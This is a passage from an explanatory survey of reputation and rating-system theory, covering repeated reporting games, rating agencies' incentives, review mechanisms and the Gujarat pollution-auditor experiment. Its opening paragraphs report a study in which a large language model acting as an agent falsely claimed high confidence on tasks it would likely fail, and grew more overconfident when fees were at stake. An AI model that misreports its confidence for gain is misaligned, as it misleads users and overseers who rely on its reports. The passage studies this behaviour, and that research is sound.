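Arghal and colleagues then put a large language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the importance of the current fee. The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 per cent of those it would probably complete. In the combinations where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72 per cent of them.

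The model's payoff forecasts help to explain this restraint. It forecast a 68 per cent chance that the user would accept a confident report when she was certain to accept it, and it expected less than half of a future fee that was guaranteed. When its forecasts favoured one report, it chose that report in 95 per cent of cases. It was more honest than the theory predicts largely because it underestimated how much it could gain from dishonesty, so better forecasting might make it less honest.

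The researchers calculated from the model's measured behaviour that a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from an honest agent. About 71 per cent of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, because its reports no longer separated easy tasks from hard ones well enough. These figures are averages over a grid of beliefs the researchers chose, and a mathematical rule stood in for the user. They show how one model responded to a particular incentive and don't estimate losses in any actual market.

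In a further test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions without being told its chance of success. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82 per cent and its accuracy 73 per cent. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90 per cent, accuracy fell from 87 to 74 per cent.

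A rater who compared many of these reports with the results would notice that the model was overconfident. But about half of that overconfidence existed before the model had anything to gain from it. To distinguish that half from the rest, the rater would also have to ask the same questions when no fee was at stake.

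## What changes when the audience is long-lived and strategic?

A client who deals with the company once cares only whether the next report is likely to be true. A regulator, large customer or standing rater will deal with the company again, so it also cares how relying on this report would affect the company's later behavior. The company can still convince such an audience that its next report will be truthful, because Bayes' rule works the same way however long the audience lives. But even if the audience believes the report, it may refuse to rely on it.

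### Believing a report without relying on it

Mailath and Samuelson show this with an example adapted from Schmidt's *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (1993). In a relabeled version, a company reports to the same large customer every period. The customer can rely on the report, ignore it, or demand a retest, which costs a truthful company z. The company's payoff is listed first.

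| | Customer relies | Customer ignores | Customer demands a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports truthfully | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −z, 9 |
| Company shades the report | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both sides do best when the company is truthful and the customer relies on its reports. The company isn't tempted to shade a report that the customer relies on. A one-time customer who expected the truth would rely on the report, because doing so yields 10 instead of 9.

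The long-lived customer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the company is normal, a 10 per cent chance that it always tells the truth, and a 10 per cent chance that it is a "punishing" type. The punishing type expects the customer to rely on one report and demand a retest of the next. It is truthful as long as the customer keeps to this pattern, and shades every report after the customer departs from it.

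The customer earns an average of 9.5 per period by keeping to this pattern. If the customer relied on a report when a retest was due, it could then earn 10 per period from a normal or committed company, but at most 1 from a punishing one. That averages at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, so the customer keeps demanding retests.

The company is truthful in every period and averages (10 − z)/2. If it shaded a report, the customer would ignore its reports from then on, and it would average 1. A patient company therefore accepts the retests as long as z is below 8. When z is 7.9, it averages 1.05, barely more than the 1 it would get with no reputation, even though the customer is certain that every report is true.

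The customer never learns which type it faces, because all three types are truthful while the pattern lasts. After a thousand truthful reports, the probabilities are still 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Relying on a single report out of turn would reveal a punishing company, but the customer would then face the consequences. A one-time customer would take the risk because later customers would face them instead.

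The punishing type resembles a company that behaves well under regular checks and becomes careless once somebody skips one, so it is less contrived than it may seem. It also isn't essential, since Mailath and Samuelson cite a similar example with only a normal and a committed type, where the customer fears how the normal company would react.

The damage depends on what the audience stands to gain and lose. Suppose the customer withholds trust in a share r of periods and thinks the company is the punishing type with probability π. In the example, the customer loses an average of r per period by withholding trust and an expected 9π by giving it, so r can be as high as 9π, or 90 per cent when π is 10 per cent. In the reporting game, a client gains 1 by relying on a truthful report and loses 2 if the company turns to permanent shading. The limit is then 2π, or 20 per cent of periods, and an always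 truthful company could average as little as 1.6 instead of 2. Fear is therefore most harmful when the audience would gain little from trust and lose a lot from a bad reaction, as is often true for a safety regulator.

### Where fear has no hold

The threat of punishment can't deter an audience that is already getting its *minmax payoff*, the lowest payoff the company can hold it to when the audience responds as well as it can. Schmidt defines a game of *conflicting interests* as one where the company's favourite commitment holds the audience to this minimum. If the audience thinks the company might be committed in this way, a sufficiently patient company gets at least about its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. This result holds the audience's discount factor fixed while the company's approaches 1.

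The usual example is a shop that threatens a price war against a possible rival. The shop earns 5 if the rival stays out and 2 if it lets the rival in peacefully. The rival gets 0 by staying out, 2 from peaceful entry and −1 from a price war. A rival that expected a price war every time would stay out, because entering would earn it less than 0. So a rival that enters must expect the shop to give in soon. Each time the shop fights instead, the rival becomes more convinced that it always will. The limit on total prediction errors, which also applied to one-time clients, means that the rival can't wrongly expect the shop to give in very often.

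The reporting game doesn't meet Schmidt's condition. A client who relies on a company committed to the truth gets 3, while the client's minmax payoff is 1. The company's honesty therefore gives the client something to lose, so the theorem can support a reputation for toughness but not one for honesty.

Mailath and Samuelson also describe a weaker bound, from Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996), that applies when interests don't conflict. An audience that has become convinced of the company's conduct won't keep accepting less than its minmax payoff, which limits how badly it can treat the company. Suppose two firms both get nothing unless they use the same technical standard. Under standard A the first firm gets 3 and the second gets 1, and under standard B these payoffs are reversed. The second firm can always secure its minmax payoff of 0.75, so if it expects the first to use A, it must also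 use A at least three-quarters of the time. A patient first firm therefore gets at least about 2.25.

This bound is useless in the reporting game. A client who never relies on a truthful company still gets 2, above the minimum of 1, while the company gets 0.

### How noise can reveal what the audience fears

Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) found in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* that noise can help a company maintain a reputation with a long-lived audience. The noise that matters most here is in the company's observations of the audience's choices.

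Suppose a client in the reporting game refuses to rely on every sixth report because it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the company is the punishing type. Suppose also that the company mistakes one refusal in twenty for reliance. A punishing company that made this mistake would start shading, even though the client had kept to the pattern. Each refusal that isn't followed by shading therefore lowers the client's estimate that the company is the punishing type, without the client having to risk relying on a sixth report. After four such refusals, the estimate is below one in twelve, and the client does better by relying on every report.

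The result assumes that any signal can follow any combination of actions, and that the audience could distinguish different kinds of conduct by the company if it saw enough signals. With perfect observation, an audience that kept to the pattern would never see how the company responds to unexpected trust.

The guaranteed payoff can exceed the usual commitment payoff. According to the working paper of the same title (1993), if the audience is also patient enough, the company gets close to the highest payoff it can have while leaving the audience its pure-strategy minmax payoff. In the reporting game, that maximum is 2⅔. The client relies on every report although only one in three is truthful, and its average payoff is 1, the same as under permanent distrust. Evans and Thomas (1997), whose work Mailath and Samuelson also describe, reach this limit with perfect observation. Their result requires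 the client to believe that the company may be committed to punishing each refusal with a longer spell of bad conduct than the last.

A long-lived client can therefore end up worse off than a succession of one-time clients, who won't rely on reports that are truthful less than half the time. These theorems guarantee the company's payoff, but the company may earn it by behaving far from honestly. They also require the audience to believe in quite elaborate committed types. Mailath and Samuelson warn that such types may be hard to see as natural, and call for a better account of which types are likely.

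### When both sides are equally patient

All these results assume that the company is much more patient than its audience. This matters because a patient audience can wait a long time for the company to change its ways. A client with a discount factor of 0.9 puts only about 1 per cent of its total weight on periods more than 44 away, so hopes or fears about a later change can hardly affect what it does today. With a discount factor of 0.999, that horizon is about 4,600 periods. A company with a discount factor of 0.999 puts about 4 per cent of its total weight on the first 44 periods and 99 per cent on the first 4,600. A company no more patient than its client may therefore lose almost all the value of a reputation before the client responds to it.

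Cripps and Thomas (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, show that the party with the reputation can get little more than its minmax payoff, even when both sides like the same outcome best. Such equilibria exist as the two become equally patient and the committed type becomes unlikely. Chan (2000), in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*, finds that the problem is general when both sides choose at the same time and see each other's choices. Unless the commitment action is best for the party with the reputation whatever the other side does, a small enough chance of commitment rules out almost no equilibrium payoffs.

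Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) found another exception in *Reputation with Equal Discounting in Repeated Games with Strictly Conflicting Interests*. It applies when the audience's best response to the commitment action gives the party the highest payoff it can get without pushing the audience below its minimum, and leaves the audience exactly at that minimum. Two very patient players then end up close to this outcome. The price-war game qualifies, but the reporting game fits neither exception, because shading always gains the company 1 and the company's honesty benefits the client.

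The order of moves also matters. In *Reputation in Long-Run Relationships*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2012) study equally patient players who move in turn within each period and see each other's moves. Their positive result also covers some games where the party's best outcome gives the audience more than its minimum. Their 2015 sequel, *Reputation in the long-run with imperfect monitoring*, returns to simultaneous choices and obtains a positive result when the party sees the audience's actions with noise. The noise again exposes responses that would otherwise go untested.

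| Work | Relative patience | Interests | What each side sees | What the party can secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Party far more patient | Conflicting | Everything | Its commitment payoff |
| Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas | Party far more patient | Any | Everything | A weaker bound, useless in the reporting game |
| Celentani and colleagues | Party far more patient | Any | Noisy signals | Possibly more than its commitment payoff |
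| Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer | Equal | Strictly conflicting | Everything | The most that leaves the audience its minimum |
| Atakan and Ekmekci | Equal | Strictly conflicting, or partly shared | Everything, moving in turn | The most that leaves the audience its minimum |
| Cripps and Thomas | Equal | Common | Everything | Little more than its minimum |
| Chan | Equal | Most others | Everything | Little more than its minimum |

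### Threats that both sides would rather drop

If a small chance that the company is truly honest guarantees so little, the audience must rely more on threats to punish lies. A long-lived audience is better able to carry out these threats, because the company can later make up for what the audience loses by punishing it. But the two can also talk after a lie and agree to skip the punishment.

*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated advice to a receiver who has no other source of information. The receiver could threaten never to listen to the adviser again after a lie, but carrying out this threat would hurt the receiver too. The paper therefore considers equilibria that are *weakly renegotiation-proof*, a concept from Farrell and Maskin (1989). In such an equilibrium, the two sides never face a future that both like less than another future the same equilibrium could give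 them. Its main theorem is that the resulting payoffs stay a definite distance from those in the receiver's best equilibrium.

The reporting game has the same difficulty. If the company always tells the truth and the client always trusts it, the company gets a payoff of 2 and the client gets 3. Any punishment that leaves the company with less than 2 also leaves the client with less than 3, so both would rather cancel it and start afresh. The company can foresee this, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it.

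A punishment can last only if the client does as well during it as before. One such punishment could be for the company to tell the truth for a while after a lie, while the client relies on only some of its reports. Farrell and Maskin's conditions then limit a very patient client to an average payoff of about 2.57. In normal times, the client relies on every report and the company shades one in seven. After an unauthorised lie, the company tells the truth and the client relies on four reports in seven, which also gives the client 2.57. The client therefore has no reason to forgive early, but it has to tolerate some dishonesty from the start to make the threat credible.

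### Private beliefs fade too

A regulator may keep its opinion of a company in an internal file, so the company doesn't know how good its reputation is. One might expect this to keep the company careful, because in the earlier argument for why reputations fade, a company started shading once it knew that clients' beliefs had settled.

*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, shows that this secrecy doesn't stop the reputation from disappearing. Both sides see noisy public signals, and neither sees the other's actions. The conditions are much like those for one-time clients, except that each side must be able to work out the other's conduct from enough signals. The committed type may also follow a strategy that responds to past signals, as long as a normal company would eventually have something definite to gain by deviating from it.

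The proof depends on the company being able to infer the audience's opinion from the audience's behaviour. If the regulator's private records lead it to act as if it were convinced of the company's honesty, the public signals eventually make the company almost sure of this, and the earlier argument then applies. An audience facing a normal company therefore becomes certain of the company's type in the long run, however patient either side is. The speed has a common bound across all equilibria, so no choice of equilibrium can postpone the loss of reputation indefinitely.

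As with one-time clients, honesty can continue after the belief has faded. There is more scope for this when both players are patient, because threats alone can then support a great deal of honesty.

### A reputation for vigilance

The audience can have a reputation of its own. In Lukyanov's *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (2025), a sender secretly chooses each period whether to deceive, and a receiver publicly chooses whether to trust or check. Checks are always accurate. The sender may be committed to honesty, and the receiver may be committed to checking every time.

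In the equilibria Lukyanov describes, the receiver checks when the sender's reputation for honesty is low enough, and the sender deceives when the receiver's reputation for vigilance is low enough. Each check that finds the truth improves the sender's reputation, so checks become less frequent over time. When the receiver trusts the sender instead of checking, the sender's reputation doesn't change, because nobody learns what the sender did. But the receiver's reputation for vigilance is destroyed immediately, since the vigilant type never trusts.

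The formulas are less reliable than the general picture. In Lukyanov's payoff equation, a sender caught deceiving gets nothing afterwards, so the sender should be indifferent when the gain from deceiving equals the chance of a check times the full discounted value of continuing after a clean check. The published condition subtracts the value of continuing after trust from that full value, so its formula for the required frequency of checks doesn't follow from the payoff equation. Lukyanov also claims that a finite probation can replace ending the relationship without changing when either side acts, but the proof compares probation with the same faulty condition.

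Few real raters check everything, so a more natural reputation for a rater is one for checking at random, often enough to deter lies. Suppose a rater loses 1 each time it checks a report and 10 each time it leaves a lie unchecked. The company gains 1 from an unchecked lie, loses 4 if the rater catches it, and gets 0 by being honest. It will be honest if the rater checks more than 20 per cent of reports. But a rater that is sure the company is honest has no reason to check. If they meet only once, the rater therefore checks 20 per cent of the time and the company lies 10 per cent of the time, so the rater loses 1 on average. A rater that could commit to checking a random 25 per cent of reports would face no lies and lose an average of only 0.25 per report.

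*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds a similar advantage when an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. Without commitment, both sides randomise at each stage while visits remain. If the inspector can commit to the same random schedule, the other side obeys the rules until the visits run out.

Here the conflict of interest helps the rater. Frequent checks hold the company's payoff to 0, which is its minmax payoff because it can always secure 0 by being honest. Mailath and Samuelson extend Schmidt's theorem to random commitments of this kind. If the company thinks that the rater may be committed to the 25 per cent rule, a rater that is much more patient than the company can bring its own average cost close to 0.25 in every equilibrium. The theorem assumes that each side sees the other's conduct, so the company must at least be able to see the checks. The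 theorem can thus support the rater's reputation for vigilance, which keeps the company honest, even though it did not support the company's own reputation for honesty.

However, a rule with fewer checks takes longer to establish. Suppose there is initially a 1 per cent chance that the rater is committed to its rule, and a different company comes each period and sees all past checks. If the rater checks 25 per cent of reports, the entropy bound implies that there will be at most about 620 periods in which companies expect too few checks to deter them. If it checks half, the limit is about 21. Checking 25 per cent is hard to distinguish from checking 20 per cent, which wouldn't be enough to deter companies.

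### Which assumptions fit a standing rater

A regulator usually outlasts the companies it supervises, whereas most of the results that protect a company's reputation assume that the company outlasts its audience. The regulator's longer life does help it sustain its own reputation for vigilance. But the officials who make the decisions may be less patient than their agency. An official who will leave in two years is more like a one-time client, and may be readier to trust a company because a successor will deal with the consequences. That official also has less reason to spend resources on checks whose benefit comes later.

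Noise is less likely to help a company facing a regulator than it is to help the player building a reputation in Celentani and colleagues' model. Regulators tend to announce approvals and inspections, so companies rarely mistake a refusal for trust. A regulator could gather some of the missing evidence by relaxing its checks on a small, random part of a company's work, where a bad reaction would do little harm. But as with Sobel's adviser, good conduct when little is at stake is weak evidence of how the company would act if the stakes were high.

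The number of long-lived opponents also matters. *Reputation in dynamic games* (1996) considers one large player facing a continuum of small ones, such as a government setting policy for many citizens. It gives conditions under which a very patient large player does almost as well as it could against opponents who respond optimally over a long finite horizon. But the abstract of *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* reports that several long-lived opponents can severely restrict a dominant player's ability to build a reputation. What works for a company with a large public may therefore not work with a few major customers.

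Much also depends on whether the rater itself decides to trust the company. A licensing authority does, so it may withhold trust from a company it believes is honest because it fears what trusting it would lead to. A rater that only checks reports and publishes its findings leaves that decision to clients. If each client deals with the company only once, the results for one-time clients apply to the company's reputation. Being long-lived can then help keep the rater vigilant without making clients afraid to trust the company.

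## When do raters rate honestly?

Most of the results so far assume that raters report what they saw, even if they were sometimes mistaken. But raters have their own interests. Someone who reviews a purchase spends time for the benefit of strangers, may fear that the seller will refuse the next order, and may accept a refund in return for a good review. Auditors and rating agencies often collect their fees from the companies they judge.

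### Paying reviewers who agree

An operator who can't observe a service can still reward honest reviews by comparing them. Suppose a web service is equally likely to be reliable, failing 10 per cent of requests, or unreliable, failing 50 per cent. A user whose request failed should think there is a 43 per cent chance that another user's request failed too, while a user whose request succeeded should think the chance is 24 per cent.

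The operator pays a user 2 if that user and another both report a failure, 1 if both report a success, and nothing if they disagree. If others are honest, a user expects to earn more by reporting honestly. A user who saw a failure expects 0.87 from reporting it and 0.57 from reporting a success, while a user who saw a success expects 0.76 from reporting it and 0.49 from reporting a failure.

A provider could get a false good report from a user who saw a failure by paying anything above 0.30, the difference between 0.87 and 0.57. If the operator multiplied all the payments by ten, the bribe would have to exceed 3. But honesty is only one equilibrium of this scheme. If all users reported failures regardless of what they saw, each would earn 2, and nobody would gain by telling the truth.

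*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) explains why such payments can fail when the provider chooses how much effort to make for each customer. The same program handles every request to a web service, so one user's experience is evidence about another's. But a barber can be careful with one customer and careless with the next, so one customer's shave may not be evidence about another's. Suppose each customer thinks that another has a 30 per cent chance of a bad shave, whether their own shave was good or bad. Reporting a bad shave then earns an expected 0.6 and reporting a good one earns 0.7, so every customer reports a good one. The payments can fail in the same way when a company decides separately for each report whether to tell the truth.

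### Reviewers who come back

Jurca and Faltings propose a different mechanism for customers who return to the same provider. Their example is a pizza shop.

1. The customer orders a pizza for 1 or goes to a reliable restaurant and pays 1.2. A hot pizza is worth 2 to the customer and a cold one nothing.
2. The shop either sends a courier at once, which costs it 0.8, or saves the money and delivers late. A prompt courier arrives on time 99 per cent of the time.
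3. If the pizza is late, the shop can admit it and refund the full price. The operator then records a neutral result and doesn't ask for a review.
4. If the shop keeps the money, the operator asks the customer for a review. A bad review costs the shop future business, and the customer pays a fine of 0.01.

The operator punishes both the shop and the customer after a bad review because they disagree about whether the service was good, so one of them must be lying.

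If the customer orders only once, a good review avoids the fine, so the shop has no reason to hurry and the customer goes to the restaurant. A regular customer can threaten to leave forever after one cold pizza. The shop then hurries and refunds the occasional late order if its discount factor between this customer's orders is at least 0.84. Refunds are harder to sustain than hurrying, because a shop that keeps quiet about a late pizza gains 1 immediately, while each future order from the customer brings it only 0.19. If the shop's daily discount factor is 0.996, the customer must order at least once every six weeks.

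Every review in this equilibrium is true, but only because the shop never charges for a cold pizza. A customer who was charged for one would still give a good review to avoid the fine, and then stop ordering. The threat of losing customers, rather than the reviews, keeps the shop honest. The mechanism therefore does little for travellers who order once, since they can't threaten to leave and would also give a good review to avoid the fine.

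The same mechanism has worse equilibria, in which the shop sometimes delivers a cold pizza on purpose and threatens to refuse future orders from anyone who complains. Customers accept this if they still do as well as at the restaurant, where they get 0.8 per meal. If a share γ of the pizzas is cold, they get 2(1 − γ) − 1, so the shop can deliver up to 10 per cent of its pizzas cold and still get only good reviews. If the restaurant charged 1.1, the limit would be 5 per cent. An equilibrium is efficient if no other equilibrium would make one side better off without hurting the other. Jurca and Faltings prove that customers never leave a bad review in an efficient equilibrium, so any false reviews there are good ones.

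Customers can do better by building a reputation for complaining. Suppose a bad review costs the shop 2.5, its discount factor is 0.95, and it thinks some customers always review honestly despite the fine. If it thinks 40 per cent of customers are like this, it will deliver at most one cold pizza to a customer who complains every time, so an ordinary customer gains by complaining. If it thinks only 20 per cent are, it may deliver three, and complaining may then bring an ordinary customer an average of only 0.705, slightly less than the 0.71 from keeping quiet and then doing no better than at the restaurant. A bad review must also cost the shop more than the price of a pizza, or the shop would profit from delivering a cold pizza even when it expected a complaint.

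A malicious customer may want to harm the shop with false complaints. If no other kind of customer ever complains about a hot pizza, the first false complaint reveals that the customer is malicious, and the shop can protect itself by making no effort on later orders and refunding them. But if ordinary customers sometimes complain by mistake, a malicious one can pass as ordinary and complain falsely about up to roughly 8 per cent of orders before the shop would rather lose the business.

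### Rating agencies and their fees

In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), concern for reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. The paper examines the argument, often made by agencies, that they wouldn't risk their reputation for a fee. It was written after critics accused the agencies of having been too lax before the subprime crisis.

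An agency has more to lose from a false AAA rating if it also earns income from other work. Suppose it is asked to rate one complex product per period, and earns 1 if it gives the product AAA and nothing if it refuses. Half the products deserve AAA. If the agency gives AAA to one that doesn't, there is a 10 per cent chance that the product fails publicly and the agency loses all its business. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agency's future income is worth nine times what it earns in one period. An honest agency earns an average of 0.5 per period from complex products, plus w from other work. A false AAA earns it 1 now but reduces its expected future income by 0.1 × 9 × (0.5 + w). The agency therefore stays honest only if w is at least 0.61, which is 55 per cent of its average total income.

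That share depends on economic conditions. If only 5 per cent of the bad products failed, as might happen in a boom, the agency would have to earn more than three-quarters of its income from other work. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, list default probabilities, fee income and competition for analysts among the conditions that affect the value of an agency's reputation.

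In Mathis and colleagues' model, when a rating agency earns much of its income from complex products, there is always some chance that it is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate its ratings. It builds up trust and then exploits it, like the companies that cheat as soon as their short record is clean. Mathis and colleagues also find that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA rose over eight years.

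This trend fits the model, but published ratings can rise even if every agency is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009), issuers can collect several ratings and publish only the best. Suppose a product deserves a score of 70, and each of three honest agencies is equally likely to score it 10 points too high or too low. The best of the three scores averages 77.5. If the errors were only one point, as they might be for a simple product, the best score would average 70.75.

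Other evidence is harder to explain by shopping alone. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

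A fee from the rated party need not corrupt a rating if it doesn't depend on the result. In *The Dual Role of Ratings* (Vong 2019), a firm pays in advance to join a rating scheme whose rules the rater can't change later. Customers pay the firm what they expect its service to be worth, so the firm will pay most for ratings that give customers good reason to expect high quality. If high quality costs little enough to provide, a rater that wants the largest fee will design a scheme that keeps a competent firm working hard. Like Ekmekci's systems, the scheme withholds enough information to keep customers unsure of the firm's type.

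Vong cites an estimate that the three largest credit rating agencies receive about 90 per cent of their revenue from issuers. His result applies to them only if they can bind themselves to their own rules. He suggests that concern for their reputation may bind them, but in Mathis and colleagues' model that concern is too weak when complex products dominate an agency's income.

### Grading several clients together

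An agency that wants its clients to look good may gain credibility by publishing all their grades together. *Credible Ratings* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2008) compares three ways of grading. One of its examples is an economics department that grades its PhD graduates for employers.

Under individual rating, each employer sees only one candidate's grade. Suppose half the graduates are good, and the department is willing to inflate a weak graduate's grade only if employers are at least 80 per cent sure that a graduate with a good grade is good. It then inflates a quarter of the weak graduates' grades, which brings employers' confidence to exactly 80 per cent. The department would be better off if it could commit to honest grades, because inflation makes employers discount even the good grades that graduates deserve.

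Under centralised rating, the department knows every graduate's quality and publishes all the grades. If the graduates' qualities are independent, employers know that about 50 out of 100 should be good. If the department gave 90 of them good grades, employers' confidence that any one of the 90 is good would fall to about 56 per cent, so inflating one graduate's grade hurts the others with good grades. This check is weaker if graduates tend to be mostly good in some years and mostly bad in others, because the department can present a bad year as a good one.

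Under decentralised rating, a different professor grades each graduate without knowing how good the others are, and the department again publishes all the grades. If the graduates' qualities are independent, decentralised rating is no better than individual rating. If they are strongly correlated, a single inflated grade looks suspicious beside many bad ones, and grading can be almost completely honest. Payments for matching reviews use the same kind of evidence.

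Damiano and colleagues conclude that an agency should grade clients centrally if their qualities are weakly correlated and separately if they are strongly correlated. They suggest the same comparison applies to a single rating agency and several competing ones. But competing agencies restrain each other in this way only if the public can compare all their ratings, which it can't do when an issuer publishes only its best one.

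### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a reform of auditors' incentives in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to its pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

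The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but checked little of their work. A reputation for leniency could therefore attract clients to an auditor. A companion article by the same researchers found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy also raised the price of an audit.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, with 233 in the treatment group and 240 in the control group. In 2009 and 2010, four rules changed for the treatment group:

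- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a few weeks. The auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

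Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants in the control group, whose auditors didn't expect the checks. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges' readings for the same plants and pollutants. The treatment figures are sums of the estimated effects.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
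| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, the chance that a violation was reported as clean fell from about 65 to 14 per cent. This chance is like q in the reporting game, the probability of a good rating after dishonest conduct.

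The auditors falsified their reports by recording levels of airborne particles just below the limit. In the control group, 73 per cent of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. A plant that only just complied was presumably less likely to attract attention than one that appeared very clean. Some falsification continued in the treatment group, where 39 per cent of auditors' readings were in that range, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

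Some audit firms worked in the treatment and control groups at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the treatment group. The reform therefore worked at least partly by changing firms' incentives, not just by attracting more honest auditors.

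The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the overall difference, and capping their most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

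Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator also treated the dirtiest plants most harshly. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit by less than 50 per cent. Accurate audits changed conduct mainly where the regulator was likely to impose a severe penalty.

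The experiment tested the reform only as a package, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or bonuses. The timing gives some evidence about the bonuses. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after allowing for trends. But the researchers didn't randomise this change, so something else could have caused the jump.

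The parts probably also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep its advantage despite back-checks. Without checks, higher pay would give auditors little reason to measure honestly, and a plant could still bribe an auditor whom the researchers had assigned.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that, for each plant in the treatment group, the reform cost 1,300 dollars and produced benefits of 7,300 dollars, though the cost figure includes only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution. They also warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

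## How should ratings be combined, weighted and timed?

Even when every rater is honest, the operator of a rating system has to decide when to publish ratings, how much weight to give old ones and how many grades to use. The choices that best inform the audience about the rated party are often not the ones that give that party the strongest incentive to behave well.

### When to publish

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a company that everyone knows to be the normal type can average at most 1.75 in the reporting game, because clients must sometimes punish it for bad luck. That ceiling assumes that everyone sees each rating immediately. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguish three changes that look alike: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which players' actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before players receive accumulated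 information. These changes are equivalent under perfect monitoring but not under noisy monitoring. In the reporting game, where monitoring is noisy, a longer delay can help.

Suppose the operator hides the ratings from both the company and its clients, then releases them in blocks of T. Clients keep relying on the company unless all T ratings in a block are bad, in which case they withdraw their trust with some probability.

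An honest company fails a block with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Shading one report raises that probability by (p − q)(1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹. Let D be the expected drop in the company's average payoff after a failed block. Shading the first report gains the company 1 − δ and costs it δᵀ(p − q)(1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹D, so the smallest drop that deters it satisfies

δᵀD = (1 − δ) / ((p − q)(1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹).

An honest company's expected loss per block is this amount times (1 − p)ᵀ, which comes to (1 − δ)(1 − p)/(p − q). That is exactly what it lost in every period when clients saw each rating immediately. It now loses it once per block, because a single threat deters lies in all T periods. The company's best average payoff is therefore

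**V = 2 − [(1 − p)/(p − q)] / (1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹).**

For a very patient company, the loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.25/T. Telling several lies in a block is no more tempting than telling one, because each lie multiplies the chance of failure by five.

The drawback is that an all-bad block is rare even for a company that lies, so the punishment must be severe. As with immediate ratings, the drop can't exceed V − 1. The table shows how much patience this requires. In the last column, δ again stands for the chance of staying in business.

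| Ratings per block (T) | Ceiling for a very patient company | Lowest δ | Expected periods in business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.769 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 0.967 | 31 |
| 3 | 1.917 | 0.996 | 276 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 0.99996 | 26,000 |

With blocks of five, a company that reports weekly would stay honest only if it expected to last about 500 years. A less extreme rule works better in practice. If clients punish the company when at least two ratings in a block of three are bad, the ceiling is 1.87, almost the same as for blocks of two, but δ only needs to be 0.947.

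Batching exceeds the old ceiling of 1.75 by hiding the first rating from the company until it has written its second report. The algebra behind that ceiling assumed that a company's prospects after a good rating could be no better than at the start. In a block of two, a company whose first rating was good is certain to pass, so its prospects have improved, but it doesn't know this. If the company could see that rating, it would shade the second report whenever the first was good, which happens nine times in ten, so clients would stop relying on second reports. The scheme would therefore fail on a platform where sellers can read their reviews as they arrive.

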